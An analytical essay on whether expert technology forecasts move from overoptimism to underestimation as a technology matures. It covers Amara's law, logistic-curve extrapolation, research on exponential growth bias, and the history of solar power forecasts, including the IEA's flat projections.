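# Do expert technology forecasts switch from overoptimism to underestimation as a technology takes off?

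## What exactly is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Projections from the 1970s greatly overestimated how much solar power the world would have in 2000, and projections made after 2000 greatly underestimated how much it would have in the 2010s. Many writers on technology see these errors as part of a general pattern in which experts expect too much of a new technology early on and too little once it starts to spread. This pattern is usually called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group.

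If experts reliably switched from overoptimism to underestimation, anyone who could tell how far along a technology was could improve on their forecasts by lowering or raising them. But the sentence people quote about this pattern is too vague to check against a record. It gives no dates, doesn't specify which effects to measure, and combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other.

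### Where the saying comes from

The earliest familiar version with a known book and year comes from J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer, rather than Amara. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), Licklider wrote that people expect too much of a single year and "underestimate what can be done in five or ten years". Futility Closet's *Amara's Law*, a short web post, sets the passage beside Amara's. Licklider introduced the idea as a modern maxim, so it was already in circulation. His version is about what people can get done, which is slightly different from what a technology does to the world.

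Amara's version is that we overestimate "the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet dates this to 1978 without naming a document. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the Institute for the Future, gives the same words without a date or source. The wording also varies. Nova (2007), in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, quotes Amara on "the short term" and "the long term" with no mention of technology. The Institute's catalogue lists several reports by Amara from the later 1970s, including *Probing the Future* (1976) and *Planning, Futures, and the Skeptics* (January 1978). One of them may well contain the sentence, but the people who repeat it do not cite one.

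The best evidence that Amara made the claim comes from Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under him for more than a decade from 1984. The science writer Matt Ridley includes Saffo's account in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo says Amara had the idea long before they met, and expects that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He says Amara thought of it as a rule of thumb and was uncomfortable when somebody else called it a law. Saffo finds vaguer forms of the idea as far back as the early 1900s, and a closely related one in Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a study from the early 1960s of how new things spread. In his view, Amara added a crisp wording and an explicit link to business forecasting. Saffo was recalling a friend decades later, and not every detail is exact. He places Amara's death in the early 2000s, but Amara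 died on the last day of 2007.

WIST (2023), a quotation site, traces Bill Gates's version to the afterword of the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* notes that people also credit Arthur C. Clarke, Tony Robbins and Peter Drucker. Licklider's sentence is well sourced, and Amara very probably said something close to the sentence named after him, but no source that a reader can look up supports the 1978 date.

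The versions of the claim disagree about when forecasts switch from too high to too low, and this matters more than who stated the claim first. Licklider puts the switch somewhere between one year and five, and Gates between two and ten. Ridley puts it at about fifteen, saying that we expect too much of an innovation's first ten years and too little of its first twenty. A ten-year forecast is therefore too low according to Licklider and Gates, but too high according to Ridley. Amara's "short run" and "long run" are compatible with all three versions and with almost any outcome, since a technology that has disappointed for thirty years could still be in its short run.

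### Two claims in one sentence

Taken literally, Amara's words describe forecasts that people make at a single moment. On this reading, someone forecasting the internet's progress in 1995 would have expected too much by 1997 and too little by 2020. The error changes sign with the horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column by the economist Shane Greenstein, states this clearly. Greenstein attributes both errors to the same way of thinking in one community of technologists "at an early moment". They overlook the frictions that slow a technology down and the way its consequences pile up afterwards.

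The other claim is that forecasts made early in a technology's life are too high and forecasts made later are too low, so the error changes sign as the technology matures. SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley* (2007) reports a talk in which Saffo said that most technologists "are surprised twice". Early on, they think a technology will succeed sooner than it does. They then lose heart just before it takes off, move on to something else, and fail to foresee how widely it will spread. McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005) makes the same point, that the direction of a planner's error depends on where the planner is on the growth curve.

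Saffo himself moved between the two claims. In January 2008, less than five months after his talk about being surprised twice, he made the horizon claim in another talk. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, *Rules of Forecasting* (2008), he argued that people expect change to be linear but technologies don't develop that way, so we "routinely overestimate short-term change" and underestimate long-term change.

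Evidence for the horizon claim does not support the maturity claim, or vice versa, because testing them requires different comparisons. Every forecast has a date it was made, a date it is about, and a horizon between them, and any two of these determine the third. A test of the horizon claim compares forecasts made on the same date about near and distant dates. A test of the maturity claim compares forecasts with the same horizon made at different stages of a technology's development, such as ten-year forecasts made when it was new and ten-year forecasts made in its middle age.

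The horizon and maturity versions of the claim can even imply opposite results. Suppose somebody collects every forecast ever made of a technology's size in 2020. The old forecasts have long horizons and were made when the technology was new, while the recent ones have short horizons and were made when it was mature. If the sign of the error depends on horizon, the old forecasts should be too low and the recent ones too high. If it depends on maturity, the old forecasts should be too high and the recent ones too low.

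Solar forecasts help distinguish a change by maturity from a change by horizon. The projections of the 1970s looked twenty years or more ahead and were too high, while later ones looked less far ahead and were too low. This fits a change by maturity and appears to be the reverse of a change by horizon. The horizon claim could still hold if 2000 was still the short run for solar power and the same forecasters would have guessed too low for 2050, but testing that would require their forecasts for 2050.

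Ridley's internet example has a similar problem. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Krugman was forecasting seven years ahead, well within the period when Ridley says we expect too much, yet he expected far too little. The quotation may be evidence about forecasts from the late 1990s, but it doesn't support the claim that short-range forecasts are too optimistic.

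### What counts as too high

The same forecasting error can be called an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on what is being estimated. In SKMurphy's report, for instance, technologists at first "underestimate how long it will take" a technology to succeed, which means they overestimate its progress. Here, both terms refer to progress, whatever unit a forecast uses. An overestimate predicts more progress than occurred, and an underestimate predicts less.

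| Measure | Overestimate of progress | Underestimate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Forecast cost is below the actual cost | Forecast cost is above the actual cost |
| Capability (what the technology can do) | Forecast performance is above the actual level | Forecast performance is below the actual level |
| Deployment (how much of it people use) | Forecast quantity is above the actual quantity | Forecast quantity is below the actual quantity |
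| Effects on society | Forecast effect is larger than the one that followed | Forecast effect is smaller than the one that followed |
| Date of a milestone | Forecast date is earlier than the actual date | Forecast date is later than the actual date |

Costs and dates are the rows to watch, because there the smaller number, or the earlier year, is the more optimistic one.

One technology can sit in different columns on different rows at the same time. MP3 compression did what its designers wanted: it shrank music files drastically and kept acceptable sound. Yet, as Digitopoly recounts, the music business did not reorganise itself around the invention. The file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted music online, but there were no licences, no settled law and no workable way to pay, and a system that joined these up took roughly two more decades to assemble. Somebody who in 1999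 had forecast the capability correctly and assumed that the commerce would follow at once would have been right on one row and too high on another. Somebody who gave up on digital music after Napster would have been too low on the second row while the first had not changed at all. (Both forecasters are hypothetical. Greenstein tells the story without citing any dated forecasts.)

Electricity is an older case of the same gap. By Ridley's account, engineers had perfected light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, but electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. A forecast about use can also be wrong when the forecast about capability is right, because buyers may want something else. VideaHealth, another of Greenstein's examples, sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they bought the product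 for its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling.

It is easy to find a switch from overoptimism to underestimation where there is none, because early predictions about a technology tend to be about society and later ones about unit costs and sales. If the early predictions are too high and the later ones too low, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the date or from the change in what was being predicted.

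### Curves, and two meanings of "inflection point"

Most explanations of Amara's law rely on the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off towards a ceiling. MBA Depot's *Paul Saffo*, a page of quotations, includes Saffo's description of the curve from the *Harvard Business Review*, in which change "putters along quietly" and then "suddenly explodes" before it tapers off. Saffo mistakenly calls this the shape of a power law, which does not level off towards a ceiling after a burst of growth. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve.

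Strictly, the inflection point of a logistic curve is its midpoint, where yearly additions peak and begin to shrink. Take-off comes earlier, when growth becomes large enough to notice. If 90% of households will eventually own a device and ownership follows a logistic curve, the inflection point comes when 45% own one, whereas take-off might come at 2% or 3%.

People use "inflection point" to mean take-off in everyday speech, and so do the forecasters. According to SKMurphy, Saffo explicitly equates the two, and Ridley's "inflexion point" is the moment, about ten years in, when a technology that people had written off becomes ubiquitous. Farnam Street repeats an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that computing had reached its inflection point after some 32 doublings, but steady doubling has no inflection point, because each year's addition is bigger than the last. The difference matters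 because a forecaster who simply extends the latest yearly additions will predict too little growth just after take-off and too much just after the midpoint, which is the actual inflection point.

Two other regularities describe cost and performance, and neither has a ceiling. Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. A decade later he revised the doubling time to two years. In its general form, the law is that a measure of cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is that cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, an item that costs 100 dollars when a factory has made a thousand will cost 80 dollars when it has made two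 thousand and 64 dollars when it has made four thousand. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* covers performance curves, experience curves and diffusion curves, but only diffusion curves describe how widely people have adopted a technology. Adoption can follow an S-curve while cost falls at a steady rate, so a surprising take-off doesn't necessarily mean that cost changed in a surprising way.

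### What a fair test needs

A forecast must have a date and a target year, and it must have been made before the outcome was known. This excludes much of the usual evidence. To show early excitement about steam, Ridley quotes a 1791 stanza in which Erasmus Darwin, physician and poet, promised that steam would "soon" drive cars and flying chariots. For the internet, he cites William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). The poem gives no target year, and a novelist need not expect the plot to come true. Scenarios are harder to classify because they are projections conditional on stated assumptions, such as unchanged policy, and the people who produce them may not regard them as forecasts. They can still be included, as long as we don't treat every miss as a misjudgement.

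The outcome has to be measurable, and it has to be the same outcome at the start and at the end. The forecasters should be comparable as well. If the early forecast comes from an enthusiast and the late one from a sceptic, as with Gibson and Krugman, the apparent swing may come from the choice of whom to quote. It is better to compare all the published forecasts of a given kind from each period, or to follow one organisation that issued them year after year.

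The sample must include technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded, and this condition probably weakens the popular claim more than any other. "Most things fail", as Saffo put it in a talk reported by SKMurphy. If a technology never takes off, hopeful forecasts are too high at every horizon and every age, and the second half of Amara's law, that we underestimate long-run effects, never comes true. If a technology ends up everywhere, you can nearly always find someone who doubted it just before it succeeded. A sample of only solar panels, personal computers and the internet is therefore nearly certain to show late underestimates because of how it was chosen.

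The last requirement is a way to define a technology's stage of maturity without hindsight. Farnam Street concedes that hype cycles, the consulting firm Gartner's picture of public expectations that peak, collapse and slowly recover, are "obvious in hindsight, but fiendishly difficult to spot" while they last. If forecasts are labeled "early" or "late" by when take-off later occurred, the label depends on the outcome, and forecasts about failed technologies get no label. Usable markers are ones that a person could have observed in the year of the forecast, such as years since the first commercial sale, cumulative production, or share of an existing market.

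Such a record would support the horizon claim if forecasts issued in the same year ran too high for near dates and too low for distant ones, across many technologies and not just the famous ones. It would support the maturity claim if forecasts with the same horizon ran too high before some marker chosen in advance and too low after it. One error in each direction is not enough, since random guessing would produce that too. The record would count against Amara's law if the errors ran mostly in one direction throughout, or changed direction with no relation to horizon or the technology's age, even if the law seemed to describe some single technology well.

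## Why would errors change sign at all?

Two people forecasting the same technology in the same year can err in opposite directions if they extrapolate by different rules. Suppose the share of households using a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 0.3 a year and a midpoint at year 20. The percentage in year *t* is then 100 / (1 + e^(−0.3(*t* − 20))), which gives 1.1% at year 5, 4.7% at year 10, 18.2% at year 15, 50% at year 20, 81.8% at year 25 and 95.3% at year 30.

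### Three rules for one curve

In year 0 hardly anybody uses the technology, so there is no past growth worth measuring. A forecaster then has little to go on except a vision of where the technology ought to end up or a target someone has set. Suppose the forecaster predicts steady growth of 2 percentage points a year. That puts the share at 20% in year 10, when the true share is 4.7%, and at 50% in year 25, when the true share is 81.8%. The forecast changes from too high to too low shortly after year 18.

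This is Amara's law in its horizon form. The forecaster doesn't have to be excitable about the short run and timid about the long run to produce it. A straight line that starts at the foot of an S-curve and rises at a moderate rate will run above the curve at first and below it later. (Later still the sign changes again, because the line passes 100% in year 50.)

Once there are a few years of data, the simplest forecasting method is to repeat the last five years' growth in absolute terms. By year 10 the share has risen 3.6 points in five years, so this rule forecasts 8.4% for year 15, against a true 18.2%. In year 20 its forecast for year 25 is exactly right, because a logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint and the next five years add as much as the last five did. In year 25 it forecasts 113.5% for year 30, against a true 95.3%. The rule therefore underestimates first and overestimates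 later, the reverse of the order in Amara's law. The pattern across horizons is also reversed. Someone in year 15 who expects another 13.5 points every five years will be too low for every date up to year 45 and too high by year 50. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, in effect followed this rule in its solar projections, which long kept yearly additions roughly flat.

Repeating the last five years' percentage growth gives a third set of errors, all of them too high, because percentage growth on a logistic curve falls every year. At first it falls so slowly that the rule works well, giving 4.9 for year 10 against a true 4.7. By year 15 the share is 3.8 times what it was in year 10, and multiplying by 3.8 again gives 70 for year 20, against a true 50. Epidemic modellers have the same problem. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* simulated 500 outbreaks that grew very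 slightly slower than exponentially and fitted a pure exponential curve to them. The fit rapidly got worse as the growth phase got longer.

| Forecast made in | Target year | True share | Vision from year 0 | Same absolute growth | Same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.7 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 18.2 | 30 | 8.4 | 20.5 |
| Year 15 | Year 20 | 50.0 | 40 | 31.7 | 70.2 |
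| Year 20 | Year 25 | 81.8 | 50 | 81.8 | 137.0 |
| Year 25 | Year 30 | 95.3 | 60 | 113.5 | 133.7 |
| Year 30 | Year 35 | 98.9 | 70 | 108.8 | 111.0 |

The direction of the error therefore depends on the forecasting rule as well as on the technology's stage. Neither of the rules that extend past growth produces forecasts that switch from too high to too low. Repeating the original vision regardless of events could produce that switch, but in year 20, with the share already at 50, it would mean forecasting no growth for the next five years. It is more believable that forecasters begin with visions and targets and later move to cautious straight-line forecasts. Their forecast for year 10 is then four times too high, and the one they make in year 15 is more than a third too low.

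Even then, the underestimates last only until the strict midpoint. Forecasters who keep extrapolating in a straight line after year 20 overestimate again, so the errors run high, low, high. Amara's law covers the first two. An explanation of the law has to account for both the early forecasters' overoptimism and the later ones' excessive caution, and most of the proposed causes account for only one.

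### People underestimate growth that compounds

A forecaster may deliberately extrapolate in a straight line, but people also tend to do this without meaning to, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the first well-known experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue rising series of numbers by intuition. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before.

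*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, describes the answers with a simple model. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as though it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the exponent that they take into account, and α is a general willingness to write down large numbers, usually close to 1. For most people in the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.20 when they saw the numbers in a table and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If the series above covers 1971 to 1975, the right answer for 1980 is 22,026. With an α of 1, somebody using the table would say about 400, and somebody using the graph about 180.

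Seeing more data did not improve people's forecasts of exponential growth in a 1978 experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They showed 128 psychology students the same growth curves as sets of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. People probably judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers lie closer together. If so, a forecaster who gets quarterly instead of annual figures for a young technology could forecast less growth.

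The Covid-19 pandemic prompted many replications. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics, how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days if infections grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the answers were too low. Straight-line growth, which adds 26% of the original 974 each day, gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to that than to the correct answer. Students who instead read that infections doubled every three days did better, with a median of 256,000. When the growth rate was 9% a day, the median answer was 5,000 and the correct answer was 13,000.

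*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found something closer to Amara's pattern. In March 2020, the researchers asked Americans to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the period by 45.7%. But participants were estimating the recent past and may have roughly known the overall level from the news, which would make their line cross the real curve near the middle. A forecaster at the start of a curve doesn't have that information.

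If the households' forecaster has this bias, with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, the five-year forecast from year 10 is 6.4 against a true 18.2. From year 20 it is 61.2 against 81.8, and from year 25 it is 90.2 against 95.3. The forecast is too low at every stage, and the proportional error is largest at the beginning. Exponential growth bias can therefore explain why people underestimate a technology that is taking off, but it can't explain early overoptimism, because on its own it predicts forecasts that are too low from the start.

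Two of the pandemic experiments suggest that the bias gets worse at later stages of growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed people in many countries several weeks of real case numbers and asked them to predict later weeks. People in countries further into the epidemic under-predicted by more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found the largest underestimates when they drew the curve on an ordinary scale and presented it as part of a more advanced epidemic. On a logarithmic scale, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, estimates were much more accurate and the stage made no difference. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended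 straight lines with almost no bias, which helps explain why estimates were better on the logarithmic scale.

The bias also depends on whether the numbers rise or fall, which matters for forecasts of cost. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, reasoning that the same process can look quite different as people per square mile and as square miles per person. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Extending a falling series in a straight line even errs the other way. If something costs 100 dollars, then 80, then 64, repeating the last drop gives 48, while a steady 20% fall gives 51.20, so the straight line overestimates progress. Exponential growth bias should therefore distort forecasts of how widely people use a technology much more than forecasts of its price, and large underestimates of how fast a price will fall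 need some other explanation.

Professionals may share this bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it in people with mathematical training or experience of growth processes, and in people paid for accuracy. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of the students who saw the growth rate thought that most of the others had answered too low, and 90% of the students who thought so had answered too low themselves. The results may still not carry over to professionals, because the students in the 1970s experiments had only 20 or 30 seconds for each problem and the Swiss students had no calculators, whereas an energy analyst has a spreadsheet and can choose a logarithmic chart. A professional who writes down the formula will not underestimate growth in this way, but one who finds the computed result implausible may well do so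 by lowering the number.

### Promoters and believers

The most obvious explanation for the early overoptimism is who makes the forecasts. Inventors and start-ups with nothing to sell yet have to raise money and recruit staff on promises, and modest promises raise less money. People who think a technology is hopeless rarely publish a date for it, so even if every forecaster is sincere, the published forecasts will come mostly from believers. Both effects push forecasts of progress too high, most strongly before there are sales to look at. They should fade as the technology matures, but they would not push later forecasts too low.

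Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined optimism in two large surveys of technology experts, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria in 1998. Both were Delphi surveys, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic, and among them, those working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. The difference was greatest on questions closest to their commercial interests, such as whether an innovation would happen and who would lead in exploiting it. Both surveys were less than ten years old when Tichy wrote, so the results are probably better evidence of which experts are relatively hopeful than of how things turned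 out.

Tichy attributes the optimism partly to the experts' involvement in their field, which could mean self-interest or sincere enthusiasm, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. A test from project planning narrows the possibilities a little. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared technical, psychological and political explanations for inaccurate project forecasts. If poor data and models were to blame, the errors should scatter around zero. Instead, they average well away from zero, which points to bias.

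One-sided errors are weaker evidence of a biased forecaster for technologies than for construction projects. If a technology grows along an S-curve, a forecaster with no stake in the outcome who assumes each year will add the same amount as the last will be too low in every year before the midpoint. Everyone else who uses the same rule will be too low as well, even though only the model is wrong. A one-sided record of solar or computing forecasts therefore can't by itself show that forecasters were engaged in wishful thinking or hostile to the technology.

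### Friction and missing complements

Experts can also be too optimistic early on because they focus on the technology and overlook the people who have to use it. Tichy found that top-rated experts underestimated the problems of turning an idea into a product and getting others to adopt it. As Greenstein describes in Digitopoly, most organisations are coalitions of departments with their own budgets and priorities, and a new tool has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the resistance of people with settled routines. It is also of little use without complementary products and arrangements, such as licensing in digital music. The AAC audio format was technically better than MP3, but its pooled patents and standard licensing terms also helped make it a suitable foundation for Apple's iPod and iTunes.

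Friction delays a technology's effects but doesn't necessarily make them smaller. For the invented technology, a forecaster who ignores friction gets the curve's shape and ceiling right but puts its midpoint at year 10 instead of year 20. The forecast is 50 for year 10, when the actual value is 4.7, and 95.3 for year 20, when the actual value is 50. It stays too high until both curves are near the ceiling, and it is never too low.

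Greenstein attributes the second half of Amara's law, long-run underestimation, to a separate oversight. Once firms have overcome the frictions, they build on each other's work in ways that no single planner could have known about. Hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet after 1995, and what they learned produced the commercial internet of 2025. A forecaster who misses this puts the ceiling too low. Suppose our forecaster expects a midpoint at year 10 and a ceiling of 50 instead of 100. The forecast is 25 for year 10, against a true value of 4.7; 47.6 for year 20, against 50; and 49.4 for year 25, against 81.8. With both mistakes, a single early forecast is too high for about 20 years and too low after that.

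This is probably the best explanation of the horizon claim, and it applies much more to use and effects on society than to what the technology can do. It depends on forecasters commonly making both mistakes, underestimating delays and setting the ceiling too low. Delays are easy to document because procurement and licensing leave records. It is harder to show that early forecasters set the ceiling too low, because few of them stated one. A technology whose frictions never go away produces only the early overoptimism, without the later underestimation. Greenstein's own example is video compression, where engineers delivered remarkable gains but the firms involved are still struggling with the negotiations.

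### Disappointment and reputation

Friction can also produce the maturity pattern if forecasters overreact to it. In the invented example, the vision was a share of 20 in year 10, but the actual share was 4.7. A forecaster who has learned from this may then rely only on the average pace so far, about half a point a year. That gives 9.5 for year 20, when the true share is 50, because growth speeds up after year 10. This is the only cause here in which the early overestimate itself causes the later underestimate. If this happens, forecasts should be too low in the years before and during take-off, with the largest errors following the largest disappointments.

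The evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal. Saffo describes technologists who lose heart just before take-off. Greenstein cites the music business after Napster, when revenues were falling and lawsuits filled the headlines. Greenstein thinks it would have been reasonable then to conclude that people had exaggerated the impact of digital music. Neither case includes dated forecasts by the same person from before and after the disappointment. Moreover, many technologies never take off, and for those the loss of faith is correct.

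A similar swing is better documented in genetics. Ioannidis and Trikalinos named it the "Proteus phenomenon", in which extreme early research claims alternate quickly with equally extreme refutations. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* gives an example from studies of links between genes and traits, where the first publication greatly overestimated the eventual pooled result and the second underestimated it. One explanation is that journal editors find a negative result interesting only after a positive one has appeared. Sceptical forecasts may likewise find an audience only after hopeful ones. The parallel is loose because a technology changes while people are forecasting it, whereas the true genetic effect stays the same.

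Forecasters who fear for their reputations might keep their forecasts low even without any earlier disappointment. In year 10, the correct five-year forecast for the invented technology is that its share will nearly quadruple, from 4.7 to 18.2. That forecast would look reckless to a committee, and a forecaster who made it and was wrong would look worse than one who was wrong along with everybody else. So we would expect underestimates when growth is fastest in percentage terms and colleagues are cautious. In a year of general excitement, the same fear would make forecasters too optimistic, because sceptics would stand out. Fear for one's reputation therefore tends to preserve whichever error is already common, and doesn't by itself determine whether forecasts are too high or too low. Forecasts can also be low without it. The Swiss students had no reputation at stake and received a flat fee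 whatever they answered, but their median was still more than sixty times too low.

Finally, the error could change sign even if no forecaster changed their mind. Promoters are most active before there is any data, so inventors and investors would write most of the early forecasts. Statistical agencies and industry analysts would join in once they had past figures to extend in a straight line. The pooled record would then go from too high to too low because different people were making the forecasts. If forecasters had instead learned to be cautious, the shift should appear within the forecasts of a single person or organisation, and it should be stronger among those who had been most hopeful before.

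## Did solar power forecasts change sign?

Governments and research institutes have published solar forecasts since the early 1970s, long enough to test the maturity claim. Most are of either cost or deployment, which is how much capacity people install. Capacity is the power that panels produce in full sun. Forecasters usually measure it in megawatts (MW) for a young national market and in gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts, for the world.

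Both kinds of forecast switched from overestimating progress to underestimating it, but at different times. Some recent deployment forecasts look too high again.

### What forecasters expected in the 1970s

McVeigh, Burtraw and colleagues (1999), in *Winner, Loser, or Innocent Victim*, compared US forecasts for five renewable technologies with what happened. They found about 60 studies, dropped those that were incomplete or too journalistic, and sorted the remaining 25 by decade of publication. For each decade they took the median projection for every fifth year, giving more weight to studies that stated their assumptions, though this made little difference to the results.

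The 1970s forecasts for photovoltaics (PV), the panels that turn light directly into electricity, differed widely. In 1974 the Federal Energy Administration, a US government agency, projected nearly 35,000 MW of capacity by 2000. In 1977 the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research body, expected almost none even by 2020. The United States had about 89 MW in 1995, so capacity would have had to grow nearly 400-fold in five years to match the Federal Energy Administration's figure.

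Later studies projected much less solar power. McVeigh and colleagues plotted the medians from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s together, and the lines fanned out, with the oldest forecasts at the top and each later set below. This pattern means that forecasters kept correcting by too little. If the forecasters of the 1980s had fully corrected for the earlier mistake, the next revision would have been as likely to go up as down.

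Government bodies and research organisations, including the national laboratories, tended to give the highest forecasts. Campaigning groups, which had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, made photovoltaic forecasts that turned out slightly low, and the utilities' institute's forecasts were low too. This is some evidence against the idea that promoters caused the early overoptimism. But McVeigh and colleagues could not find original forecasts from the solar industry, so the sample leaves out the group with the most money at stake.

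Much of the error in forecasting solar deployment came from forecasts of fuel costs. In the early 1980s, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, expected that generating electricity would cost 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1995. It cost 3.6 cents (both figures are in 1995 dollars), mainly because fuel cost 1.1 cents instead of the expected 4. Deregulation of oil, gas and railways helped make fossil fuels cheaper. Anyone who expected solar power to compete with expensive coal and oil would have forecast too much of it, even if they had been exactly right about solar panels.

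### Falling costs that fell too slowly

They were wrong about panels too. In 1975 the US government asked the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had experience with solar cells on spacecraft, to make panels cheap enough for widespread use on Earth. The project's final report, *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), gives the project's goals for 1985. Finished panels, or modules, were to sell for $0.50 a watt in 1975 dollars ($1.07 in 1985 dollars, by the report's conversion), turn 10% of the light into electricity and last for 20 years. Industry was to be able to make 500 MW of them a year.

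By 1985 the price was about $5 a watt, down from $75 in 1975 (both in 1985 dollars). Efficiency had risen from about 5% to more than 15% in the best modules. Modules had a standard ten-year warranty, up from none in 1975. American companies made about 8 MW in 1985. The project beat its efficiency target, but the price was almost five times the target and production was about a sixtieth of the target.

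The price still fell very quickly, from $75 to $5 in ten years. That is a drop of about 24% a year, but reaching $1.07 would have taken about 35% a year.

It is debatable whether the goal counts as a forecast. The experts who proposed it at a 1973 conference recommended spending $295 million in 1974 dollars on crystalline silicon, the material in question. The project received about half of that, and in 1981 the government redirected it from commercial production to long-term research. Callaghan and McDonald also estimated that a factory making 25 MW a year with the best technology of 1985 could sell modules profitably at $1.45. If so, about 90% of the gap between the goal and the actual price was due to factories being small. But this is the project's own estimate of its success, and nobody had built such a factory.

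Independent forecasts of the period were also too optimistic. In 1979 the business writers Stobaugh and Yergin projected that solar electricity would cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour by 1990, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences projected about 15 cents. According to McVeigh and colleagues, it still cost more than 20 cents in the late 1990s. The committee also expected the cost of building a plant to level off at around $3,000 per kilowatt, but it was still about $7,000.

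McVeigh and colleagues report that from the 1980s on, actual electricity costs were at or below the forecasts. Their paper is not quite consistent, though. In the main text, they describe the forecasts of the 1970s as too optimistic about electricity costs, but in a footnote they call the forecasts roughly accurate and find a clear miss only for capital costs, including in forecasts from the 1980s. On either account, cost forecasts were no longer too optimistic by the 1990s.

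### How the IEA's line stayed flat

The best-known underestimates come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey discusses a famous chart by his colleague Auke Hoekstra that plots the report's main solar projections against actual growth.

The error recurred because the agency updated its starting point each year but not its assumption about growth. Each report took the latest figure for annual installations and projected that the world would keep installing about that much every year for decades. Installations then grew, and the next report projected another flat line from the higher figure. Plotted together, the projections form a staircase of horizontal lines, with the actual curve climbing steeply past the start of each.

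If annual installations stay flat, total capacity still rises by the same amount each year. A forecast of flat installations therefore follows the rule of repeating the latest absolute growth, which gives forecasts that are too low before an S-curve's midpoint.

The main scenario in the 2018 edition projected that installations would stay at around 100 GW a year for about two decades. According to SolarPower Europe, an industry association, the world installed about 450 GW in 2023, 595 GW in 2024 and 664 GW in 2025. The 2025 figure was more than six times the projected level.

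Even the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, which was built around stronger climate policy, had annual solar installations peaking at only 657 GW in 2040. By SolarPower Europe's count, installations passed that level in 2025, 15 years earlier. A net-zero scenario sets out one way of reaching a target, so the low solar figure could reflect a preference for other technologies. But that would not easily explain why the scenario included so little solar when the market was about to deliver more anyway.

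Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine, a solar trade publication. They found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but projections of renewable growth, especially solar, were largely too low. The contrast suggests that the agency was not simply bad at forecasting. Assuming that next year will resemble this one works well for energy demand, which changes slowly.

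The reviewers have their own position to defend. Their group's research puts world solar capacity at 63.4 terawatts (a terawatt is 1,000 GW) by 2050, about four times as much as the IEA's net-zero scenario. Their finding about past editions doesn't depend on that figure, and it agrees with Hoekstra's chart.

The EIA has a similar reputation. Boston University's *Signs of Hope* describes decades in which both agencies underestimated the growth of renewables. The EIA replied to some of its critics in 2016. Its model may be one cause of the underestimates. Koomey recalls that he and others analyzed the 1999 version and found three layers of arbitrary limits on how much wind power could enter the system, which held wind back even when they added a high carbon tax.

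### Does it matter that they were scenarios?

The agencies respond that these numbers come from scenarios and are not predictions. The baselines assume existing policies, and governments have since adopted policies that favour renewables. If a country introduces a subsidy after the report comes out, the extra installations that follow don't show that the scenario was wrong.

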